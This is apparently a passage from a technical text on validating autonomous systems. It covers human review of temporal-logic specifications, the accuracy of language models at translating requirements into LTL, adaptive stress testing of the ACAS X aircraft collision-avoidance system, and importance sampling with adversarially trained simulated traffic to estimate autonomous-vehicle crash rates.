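The control group scored 62%, the group that drew trajectories without feedback scored 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback scored 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. With about 15 people left in each group after dropouts, the gap between the feedback and control groups is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so a useful gain is still possible. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications this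 time, so the size of the affirmation bias is somewhat uncertain.

Drawing three winning trajectories can also mislead people, because it keeps their attention on plans that work. One participant looked for plans that fail instead: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged." This is falsification done mentally, and Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such edge cases.

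The group is interested in ordinary users because people may reprogram robots after delivery. If users keep changing the rules, or a program infers new ones from each batch of data, someone has to check the rules again each time.

### Letting a language model translate

A language model could write formulas for people to review. The Brown University results offer some support for this, since people made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, but the reviewer would still have to catch the model's mistakes.

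*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 91.0% of robot errands, 97.2% of commands for a mine rover, and 74.0% of sentences that needed more varied nested formulas. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of Claude on each. Each model had one run. A program checked whether each formula allowed exactly the same sequences as a reference formula. This check is strict and repeatable, but it depends on the reference matching what the user meant. The tests covered only LTL, so they don't show how well the models handle STL's time windows and thresholds.

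In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa tested six somewhat older models on 15 requirements from real software documents. The best, GPT 5.2, was right on the first attempt 83% of the time. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. This let them accept more than one reasonable reading, but it relied on their ability to check formal specifications, which the Lincoln Laboratory experiments give reason to doubt. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), another language model judges any answer that doesn't match the reference exactly. It can accept a correct formula that uses different names, but it may also make the same mistakes as the translator.

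Some high scores measure only logical structure, so a rule can count as correct even if it refers to the wrong object. According to *GinSign* (2025), an earlier system called Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time in three test settings. When each symbol also had to refer to the right thing, its score fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue and 39% for a warehouse.

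Correct grammar is also much easier to achieve than correct meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the translator's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of well-formed formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% of its answers had the right meaning. Grammar-checking is useful, but it removes the errors that a computer would have caught anyway, and the remaining errors are all in well-formed formulas.

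One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's set shows how such an error gets past a reader. It allowed manual override of a system except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini produced, in effect,

G(automatic mode and not EMCON and not HERO → X(override permitted))

The formula applies only when neither EMCON nor HERO is in force, although it contains all the right terms and reads much like the requirement. During EMCON the "if" part is false, so the implication is true whatever the system does, and a system that permits override still satisfies the formula. The formula is missing G(EMCON or HERO → not override permitted). Across the six models, only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct.

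The models also wrote a short explanation of each formula. Newcomb and Ochoa found these explanations helpful but doubted they would be enough for non-experts. They recommended a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. An explanation can match the requirement even when the formula is wrong, so a reviewer who relies on the explanation could approve an incorrect formula.

Small error rates also add up over a whole specification. The robotic arm for catching space debris, described earlier, had 20 requirements. If errors were independent, a translator that was right 97.2% of the time would have a 57% chance of getting all 20 right. At 83% accuracy, the chance would be about 2%.

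### Simulators and counterexamples

These experiments are arguably artificial. Engineers know their system, can run simulations, and have model checkers, programs that search a model of the system for a trajectory that violates a formula and return it as a counterexample. They don't usually judge a specification by reading it for a minute. Siu and colleagues accept much of this. Their participants were new to the task and had little at stake, and the researchers decline to predict how people would perform in real robot validation. Greenman and colleagues also note that their participants had no solver to help them.

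Counterexamples help most when a formula is too strict, because the tool then reports acceptable behaviour as a failure and the engineer sees that the formula needs correcting. When a formula is too permissive, bad behaviour satisfies it and the tool reports nothing. *Right or Wrong* (2024) found that novices often wrote temporal properties that were too permissive.

Engineers have a better chance with a simulator, because they can watch a run and object to it without consulting the formula, but they still have to see a run that reveals the problem. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a computer pick out edge cases by choosing trajectories with robustness values just above zero. This should expose runs that barely satisfy the specification, but it would not single out trajectory B in the flag game. B visits the same squares as A, so it gets the same robustness value, and it fails only because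 of the order of events. The proposal also calls for a diverse set of trajectories, which would matter more here.

Better interfaces can help too. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to build temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour, and understood the results. However, finding examples of a behaviour is easier than judging everything a rule permits.

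*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes another approach, in which people don't see formulas. A person labels example runs and answers questions in plain language while a program works out the formula. Almost anyone shown trajectory B would call it unacceptable, and that answer would rule out the faulty flag specification. The method depends on the program choosing a run that reveals the fault. If every candidate formula allows a car to move with someone underneath, comparing the candidates will not lead the program to ask about that case.

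## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failures

A controller that rarely fails can look sound until someone happens to see a run in which it fails. Adaptive stress testing searches for such runs in simulation. Its developers first used it to find the most likely failures of ACAS X, a new system for preventing mid-air collisions.

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. In signal temporal logic, the requirement to avoid one is G(horizontal distance ≥ 500 ft or vertical distance ≥ 100 ft), with a window that covers the whole encounter. Trajectories that violate this requirement are extremely rare, so finding them is harder than writing the specification.

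### From TCAS to ACAS X

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry a collision avoidance system, and for decades this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, gives the pilot an instruction called a resolution advisory. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is its successor, and the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives the same kinds of advisory, all vertical.

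| Advisory | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Fly as intended |
| Do not climb, do not descend | Avoid that direction, or stay below a stated rate |
| Maintain | Keep the present vertical speed |
| Climb, descend | Reach 1,500 feet per minute, accelerating at ¼ g |
| Stronger climb, descend | Reach 2,500 feet per minute, accelerating at ⅓ g |

If both aircraft carry such a system, the two exchange messages so that they do not both climb or both descend.

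An advisory needs time to work. Suppose a pilot in level flight takes five seconds to respond to "climb". Accelerating at ¼ g to a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) then takes another 3.1 seconds, during which the aircraft gains 39 feet. If the advisory comes 20 seconds before the two aircraft meet, the pilot can climb about 336 feet in that time, but only 61 feet if it comes 9 seconds before.

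TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory began in the early 2010s to apply decision theory to the problem instead. ACAS X came out of that work. Its designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which a decision maker repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. Here the state includes the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and the actions are the advisories. The designers give each undesirable event a cost. A computer then finds the lowest expected total cost J from every state s:

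J(s) = the minimum over advisories a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ from state s after advisory a. The computer solves this equation before flight, working backwards from the end of the encounter, and stores the results in tables for use in the air.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert. If an advisory would cut the risk of a near collision from 3% to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.03 without it and 0.015 with it, so the system issues it. If the advisory would cut the risk from 0.8% to 0.2%, the expected penalty is 0.008 without it and 0.012 with it, so the system does not issue it. By setting the penalties, the designers decide how much risk to accept in return for fewer false alarms.

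*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces simulation results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that compare the two systems. Over nearly six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X, about a fifth lower. The reductions in two other sets of encounters were 17% and 54%. ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts.

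*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes ACAS Xu, a version for drones that chooses among five advisories about turning. A later case covers the neural networks that can replace its lookup tables.

### Choosing the disturbances

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how the remaining near collisions happen. They also used a Markov decision process, but in theirs the actions are disturbances. A search algorithm chooses the disturbances, rather than drawing them at random, and learns which ones lead to a near collision.

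Each search starts with two aircraft whose positions, speeds and headings come from a statistical model of US air traffic, learned from radar data. This starting point stays fixed, and the simulator advances one second at a time for up to 50 seconds. At each step the algorithm determines how the pilots change their speed, turn rate and climb rate. When an advisory appears, the simulated pilot obeys it perfectly after a delay of five seconds, or three seconds if the advisory revises an earlier one. The algorithm still controls turns and speed changes. The simulated sensors have no noise, so the pilots' choices are the only disturbance.

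The algorithm collects a reward at each step:

- Before the end of the run, the reward is log p(x | s), the logarithm of how likely disturbance x is in state s.
- If the run ends in a near collision, the final reward is a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- If the run ends without one, the final reward is −d, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among failures the total reward is highest for the most likely one. Here are three imaginary runs with three disturbances each, a bonus of zero and distances in feet:

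| Run | Likelihood of each disturbance | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | −2.3 | Near collision | −2.3 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | −4.8 | Near collision | −4.8 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | Missed by 800 feet | −800.3 |

Run A has the highest total. Run B also fails, but it depends on one very unlikely disturbance. Run C is the most likely of the three, but the penalty for missing gives it the lowest total. The penalty also guides the algorithm before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 800 feet.

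The scale of the penalty matters because, if the engineers measured distance in nautical miles, run C would score about −0.45, higher than both failures. Straight-line distance is also an imperfect measure of how close a run came to failure, because two aircraft passing 450 feet apart at the same height count as a near collision, but two passing 150 feet apart vertically do not.

### Searching a tree of random seeds

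The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was developing ACAS X, gave the researchers a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set, so they controlled the simulator through its random numbers. A simulator calculates these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The algorithm picks a seed for each second of the encounter, and the simulator turns it into a disturbance. A list of seeds therefore identifies a whole trajectory. To return to an earlier moment, the algorithm restarts the simulator and replays the list up to that point. Engineers can replay a failure the same way.

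The possible lists of seeds form a tree that branches every second and is far too large to search completely. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the promising branches more often than the others. Each pass has four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow branches already in the tree. At each point, choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward from that seed onwards, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there, and c is a constant.
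2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Choose seeds at random from there to the end of the run. Random seeds produce disturbances as often as the probability model predicts.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the path.

The square root gives a larger bonus to seeds the algorithm has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose that after 100 visits to a point, one seed has an average reward of −300 over 40 tries and another has −350 over 4 tries. Their bonuses are 34 and 107, so their scores are −266 and −243, and the algorithm tries the second seed again despite its lower average.

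There are so many possible seeds that the algorithm could spend all its time trying new ones. To prevent this, it adds a seed at a point only while the number already there is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that point. This allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. For each two-aircraft encounter, Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 passes and kept the trajectory with the highest total reward.

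Seeds make almost any simulator searchable, but consecutive seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm cannot take a good trajectory and adjust it slightly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network to choose the disturbances directly, setting the pedestrians' accelerations and the sensor noise as a simulated car approached a crosswalk. In all three of their scenarios, the collisions it found were more likely than those found by tree search. They reported that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, and their figures support this for two of the scenarios. In the third, the network used 800,000 steps and tree search used 1.85 million.

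### The likeliest failure and the worst one

Many falsification tools search for the trajectory with the lowest robustness value. For the near-collision rule, the robustness value at any moment is the larger of two margins, measured in feet: the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. Its lowest possible value is −100, which any two aircraft reach if they pass at the same height within 400 feet of each other. A search for the lowest value could return any such pass, even one in which both pilots dive and turn in ways that no pilot would.

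Adaptive stress testing uses the distance between aircraft only to find failures. After finding one, it searches for more likely failures, regardless of their severity. This makes the results more useful to a designer deciding which failures to prevent. Changing ACAS X to handle an implausible manoeuvre, for example, would produce more alerts on ordinary flights, and pilots would trust the system less.

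Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that no other failure can be more probable than the most likely one. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are half as likely, the chance of some failure is about 0.5%. Estimating that total requires other methods, which the next case describes.

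The limit also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a failure that is only the most likely among similar failures. They also stress that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. Minimising robustness requires no probabilities, so it remains the better choice when nobody knows how likely the disturbances are, or when severity matters most.

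### Near collisions in the simulator

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters involving an early prototype of ACAS X and found near collisions in 18. In each of the other 82, either no near collision was possible from the starting point or the search algorithm missed it.

Several failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb while her aircraft was above the other. The two aircraft crossed in height during the five-second delay before she began to climb, so she climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the next delay left too little time. In other failures, one aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot moved against the advisory before obeying it. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one swerved towards the other. Most failures had more than one cause.

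The trajectory with the crossing had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the traffic model. This value is useful only for ranking trajectories within the same model. It is not the chance that the encounter will happen, because a density depends on the units and the number of random quantities.

Given the same computing time on the same laptop, plain random sampling found no near collisions at any time allowance tested, while tree search found more as the allowance grew.

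Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters produced 25 near collisions and exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. In several of these encounters, the systems advised all three aircraft to fly at the same vertical rate, so the aircraft drew closer horizontally without separating vertically.

The cause was that the aircraft coordinated in pairs. For each pair, the messages determine which aircraft climbs and which descends. Suppose A is to pass above B and C, and B above C. A climbs and C descends, while B, which has received one message of each kind, stays level between them. But the pairs can also form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Then every aircraft receives conflicting messages and none gets out of the way. Two of the eight possible combinations are circular, but they occur in far less than a quarter of real encounters. The ACAS X developers already knew about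 the problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it. The search had rediscovered a real design flaw without any information about how the coordination worked.

The simulated pilots follow advisories far more reliably than real ones. The Air Current reports FAA figures showing that 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend. If the two pilots in an encounter decided independently, both would comply less than half the time. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that in 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 at first followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of their TCAS advisory, and missed another airliner by a few metres. A year later, a similar conflict over Überlingen in Germany ended in a collision. Lee and colleagues intended to make the pilots' responses uncertain in later work. Until a simulator includes this uncertainty,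 the most likely failure it can produce may differ from the most likely one in real flight.

### Testing one system against another

Some encounters would defeat any collision avoidance system. To find weaknesses specific to ACAS X, Lee and colleagues used a method they call differential adaptive stress testing. They ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one using ACAS X and the other TCAS. The search's reward increased if the ACAS X aircraft had a near collision and decreased if the TCAS aircraft did. It also increased with the distance by which the TCAS aircraft missed each other and with the likelihood of both trajectories.

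The search covered 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best trajectories from each. Of these 27,000 trajectories, 28 had a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. With the two systems swapped, the search found 39 that had a near collision only under TCAS.

In one ACAS X failure, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but during a five-second delay the aircraft closed by more than 700 feet and crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened the advisories in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In another case, TCAS succeeded because it alerted the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts, and these failures are one consequence of waiting.

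TCAS had different problems. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other head-on at almost the same height. They crossed in altitude just as TCAS issued its first advisories, so obeying them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the pilots' delay led to a second crossing, and a third crossing ended in a near collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them. Better tracking may have helped ACAS X. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude readings rounded to 25 feet, but ACAS X does so with less error and delay.

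Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures than ACAS X. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because trajectories from the same starting encounter can be nearly identical. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starting encounters and the TCAS failures from 22. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The millions of randomly sampled encounters are better evidence that ACAS X is safer overall, while the differential test is more useful for finding the encounters where ACAS X does worse.

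Engineers can also use the differential test to compare a new release with the previous one, which helps when a system changes often. The test also works for a frozen learned controller, because the search does not depend on the controller's internals. Adaptive systems are harder to test, because replaying a list of seeds reproduces a trajectory only if the system starts each pass in the same condition. A system that kept what it had learned from one pass would respond differently to the same seeds in the next. Engineers would have to restore its earlier settings before every pass, and the failures they found would apply only to those settings.

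### Sorting failures into readable kinds

Lee and colleagues sorted their first failures by hand, which becomes impractical when there are hundreds. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues automated the sorting using 10,000 simulated encounters from the stress tests, of which 863 ended in near collisions. The data for each encounter contained 77 quantities, including altitudes, pilot commands and advisories, recorded every second for 50 seconds.

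Their method builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that divides the encounters into smaller and smaller groups. An ordinary decision tree tests single values, such as whether the climb rate at second 34 exceeds some threshold. This works badly when the same event happens at second 34 in one encounter and second 29 in another. The grammar-based tree uses questions in temporal logic, such as F(advisory active and pilot responding), which is true if both conditions hold at the same time at least once. A grammar, a set of rules for building formulas, excludes meaningless questions, such as those that compare a heading with a climb rate.

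To choose each question, a program breeds formulas by swapping and altering their parts, and keeps those with the lowest score:

score = w₁ × impurity + w₂ × length

Impurity measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. If a fraction f of a group's encounters ended in near collisions, the group's impurity is 2f(1 − f), which is 0 when all the encounters ended the same way and 0.5 when half ended in near collisions. The program adds the impurities of both groups. Length is the number of parts in the formula, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much accuracy the program will give up for a shorter formula. The program then repeats the process within each group. The answers along one path through the tree, joined with "and", describe a group, and a simple substitution turns that description into English.

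One such tree, four questions deep, produced 16 groups, six of which were near collisions. In one group, an aircraft swerved vertically a few seconds before passing another. In a second, the aircraft crossed in altitude early, ACAS X held off on issuing an advisory because they seemed to be separating, and then they turned back towards each other. In a third, they crossed while a pilot was still reacting to the first advisory, a timing problem that Lee and colleagues had also found by hand.

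The grammar-based trees correctly classified 95.9% of encounters not used in training, against 93.8% for ordinary decision trees. Answering "no near collision" every time would have scored 91.4%, so a fairer measure averages the success rates for near collisions and for other encounters. On that measure, the grammar-based trees scored 90.5% and ordinary trees 80.8%.

The evidence that people can understand the groups is weaker. Lee and colleagues measured readability by the number of symbols in a formula, about 5.4 on average, and did not test readers. In the capture-the-flag experiments described earlier, the length of a formula had no detectable effect on how well people judged it. Engineers have an easier task here because they can see plots of a group's encounters alongside its description. The ACAS X developers used the results in their work.

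### Repeated failures and unavoidable ones

A search can find many failures but few kinds of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. In 5,000 runs, its search found 4,394 failures, against 5 for random sampling and none for routes drawn from a real navigation database. But many of these failures were caused by two waypoints in almost the same place. In one example, waypoints about 486 feet apart made the predicted path overshoot a turn by 3 nautical miles. Such a bug is worth fixing, but an engineer needs only a few examples of it.

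The reward encourages repetition because, once the algorithm has found a failure, it can gain more by making small improvements to that failure than by looking for an unrelated one. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the system could have prevented the failure. In two of the three crosswalk scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested, the most likely collision was the pedestrian's fault, so it didn't show the designer how to improve the car. The collision in the third scenario did point to an improvement, because the car had ignored a pedestrian until she stepped off the kerb.

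Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to deal with both problems. To exclude collisions the car could not have avoided, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules about safe distances described in the Uber case. A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had broken those rules for more than a set fraction of the run. For runs without such a collision, the final penalty depended on the share of the run in which the car broke the rules, instead of on its distance from the pedestrian. With the original reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision, whereas with the new one it had broken the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise caused it to keep driving as a pedestrian walked out in front of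 it.

To reduce repetition, they rewarded failures that differed from those already found. They divided each path into n segments, took the centre of each segment, and measured the average distance between matching centres:

D = (1/n) × Σ |c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ|

Here c₁ᵢ and c₂ᵢ are the centres of segment i on the two paths. The researchers tested this reward on two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk and asked for 25 failures each time.

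| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The two cars come too close | 0 | 6 |

This is a clear improvement, although pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures. The researchers did not combine the two rewards, leaving that for later work. Different paths can also have the same cause, so rewarding distance between paths does not guarantee finding new causes.

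The rule about blame removes every collision excused under RSS, including any excused wrongly because of a gap in the RSS rules or poorly chosen parameters. A search that uses a specification to discard failures cannot help validate that specification. Engineers could keep the excused collisions in a separate list and review a sample. Differential testing avoids part of the problem, because if another system handled the same starting state and seeds safely, the failure was probably avoidable.

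### Where ACAS X stands now

RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their tests contributed to the case for it. Adoption has been slow. According to an undated FAA presentation, nobody had applied for approval of equipment under the first US standard for ACAS Xa, which took effect in February 2020. The agency was reviewing a revised version. The presentation may be out of date, and the International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS X as already in US airspace. But about a year after the Washington collision of January 2025, FlightGlobal reported that proposed legislation would press the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X, which suggests that few aircraft were using it.

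European rules now accept either ACAS Xa or the latest TCAS standard on aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. The ATM Master Plan's *Enhanced Airborne Collision Avoidance for Commercial Air Transport normal operations* lists first operation in Europe as planned for the end of 2025 and full operation for the end of 2035. As recently as October 2026, Morast (2026) recommended in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* that operators combine TCAS with ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast.

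Versions for other aircraft are still in development. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the company tested an ACAS X-based system for uncrewed aircraft in flights around a California airport. The tests examined how the system's behaviour changes near airports, and the company gave the data to the committees that write the standards.

The Washington collision, between an airliner and a military helicopter over the Potomac, also prompted simulations of ACAS X. At a hearing in July 2025, the FAA's TCAS programme manager, Neal Suchy, said a prototype for helicopters, ACAS Xr, would have warned the helicopter's crew about the airliner 73 seconds before the crash. However, both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress resolution advisories at low height. Suchy said either system, as designed, would have warned of nearby traffic but not told the pilots to climb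 or descend.

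## Simulated traffic trained to cause crashes: estimating how often failure happens

Adaptive stress testing finds the most likely failure but does not estimate how often a system fails, which depends on the total probability of all its failures.

When a car seldom crashes, ordinary simulation can take hundreds of millions of runs to estimate its crash rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, cut the number of runs by a factor of about 2,000. They trained the other cars in the simulation to drive dangerously at certain moments, then corrected the crash count for the extra danger.

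### Counting crashes the slow way

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws disturbances with the probabilities given by the traffic model and estimates the probability of failure as the fraction of runs that fail. If the true probability is p, the estimate from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, this is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p, where np is the expected number of failures. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

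Feng and colleagues accepted a less precise estimate, with a 90% confidence interval reaching 30% either side, which requires (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes. In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway and crashed 1.58 times per ten million drives. At that rate, observing 30 crashes would take about 190 million drives.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then counts each one for less. Let p(x) be the probability of trajectory x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic that the testers simulate, called the proposal. Summing over all failures,

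P(failure) = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]

Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over runs drawn from q. The testers give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), give each safe run zero, and average over all the runs. If the altered traffic makes a crash 1,000 times as likely, that crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The method works only if q can produce every failure that p can.

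Without the weights, the result would be the crash rate in the simulated traffic rather than in real traffic. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that probabilities may mislead when testers speed up the process. Engineers have used weighted estimates on cars for two decades. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, applied a method that adjusts the proposal distribution as results come in.

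A small example is the chance that a standard normal variable x, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 5. It might represent a sensor error large enough to cause a crash. The true answer is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling would need some 350 million draws for 10% precision. Take as the proposal a normal with the same spread, centred on 5, so that half its draws exceed 5. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

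p(x)/q(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x)

Suppose the first four draws are 4.6, 5.2, 5.9 and 4.1. The two above 5 have weights of exp(−13.5) = 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ and exp(−17) = 0.04 × 10⁻⁶, and the others count as zero. The average over all four is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is already close to the true probability, though partly by luck. About 570 draws reduce the standard error to 10%.

### A precise estimate that is half the truth

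Now suppose that an error beyond 5 in either direction causes a crash. The true probability doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. With the proposal still centred on 5, a tester will in practice never draw a value below −5, which is ten standard deviations from the centre. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, half the true probability, even though its standard error is only 2.4%.

Formally, the estimate is still unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions would be correct. About once in 10²³ draws, a value below −5 would turn up with a weight above 10¹⁶ and make up the difference. But the 10,000 draws contain no sign of the missing half. The equivalent mistake on a road would be to simulate traffic in which many cars cut in from the left and almost none from the right.

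The ideal proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Every weight would then equal P(failure), so one run would be enough to find it. But writing down this proposal requires knowing P(failure) already, so testers approximate it.

Long trajectories make that harder, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If a proposal shifted 100 independent standard normal disturbances by only 0.5 each, the average squared weight would be e²⁵, about 70 billion, and a few runs could dominate the estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue that existing importance sampling does not scale to systems that make many decisions in a row. They let the proposal depend on the current state.

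### Teaching traffic when to be dangerous

Feng and colleagues avoided runaway weights by leaving the traffic's behaviour unchanged nearly all the time. Their simulated cars follow a statistical model of human driving, fitted to recordings from two University of Michigan programmes. Every tenth of a second, each car either changes lane or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking.

A formula called the criticality measure gives a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second. At critical moments, it also identifies the most threatening car and that car's most dangerous manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability that the car performs it. At other times, every car drives normally and the weight is 1.

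Suppose the probability that a human driver would cut in at a particular moment is 0.0001, and the network raises it to 0.1. If the car cuts in, the weight for that step is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. Otherwise, it is 0.9999/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

The network learns these probabilities by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a reward. The reward is zero for a safe run and −W × W_b for a crash, where W is the crash's weight under the network's traffic and W_b is its weight under the traffic used to generate the training runs. Averaged over those runs, the reward equals the negative of the mean squared weight of crashes in the network's traffic, so a higher average reward means a less variable estimate.

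Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because almost all its data came from uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning discards the uneventful steps and joins up the rest. To improve the network, it averages the following quantity over critical steps only:

Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, ∇ is the slope with respect to the network's parameters, and Q is the average reward that follows. In an uncritical state the choice of action makes no difference to what follows, so Q is the same for every action and comes outside the sum:

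Q(s) × Σ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) = Q(s) × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = Q(s) × ∇1 = 0

Uncritical steps therefore contribute zero on average and only add noise, so discarding them introduces no bias. In a preliminary task, the network controlled the eight cars nearest the test car and was trained only to cause crashes. Discarding uncritical steps removed 99.3% of the data, and the cars learned to cooperate. In one crash, three of them boxed the test car in.

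The tests underestimated the crash rate when the network learned from traffic it controlled itself. The network never encountered crashes caused by manoeuvres it didn't try, and because crashes carried a negative reward, it could increase its reward by avoiding those that were hard to estimate. This is the same error as missing one side of the bell curve. Feng and colleagues corrected it by training the network on traffic in which the dangerous manoeuvre had a fixed 1% chance of occurring.

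### How large the speed-up was

The table gives the number of runs needed to reach the 30% precision target.

| Setting | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
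| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two Michigan tracks, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual cars. A computer placed the Lincoln in a virtual copy of the track and sent it the virtual cars' positions by radio, so any crash was simulated and caused no damage.

The much higher ratios on the tracks come from tests that used simpler models of human driving. Feng and colleagues made this simplification because they estimated that even trained traffic would otherwise need around 10,000 laps of 4 kilometres each, or 40,000 kilometres, which was too much for a university group. The simulated ratios, roughly 1,000 to 2,400, are therefore the better guide to what the method saves in realistic traffic. None of the ratios include the computation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

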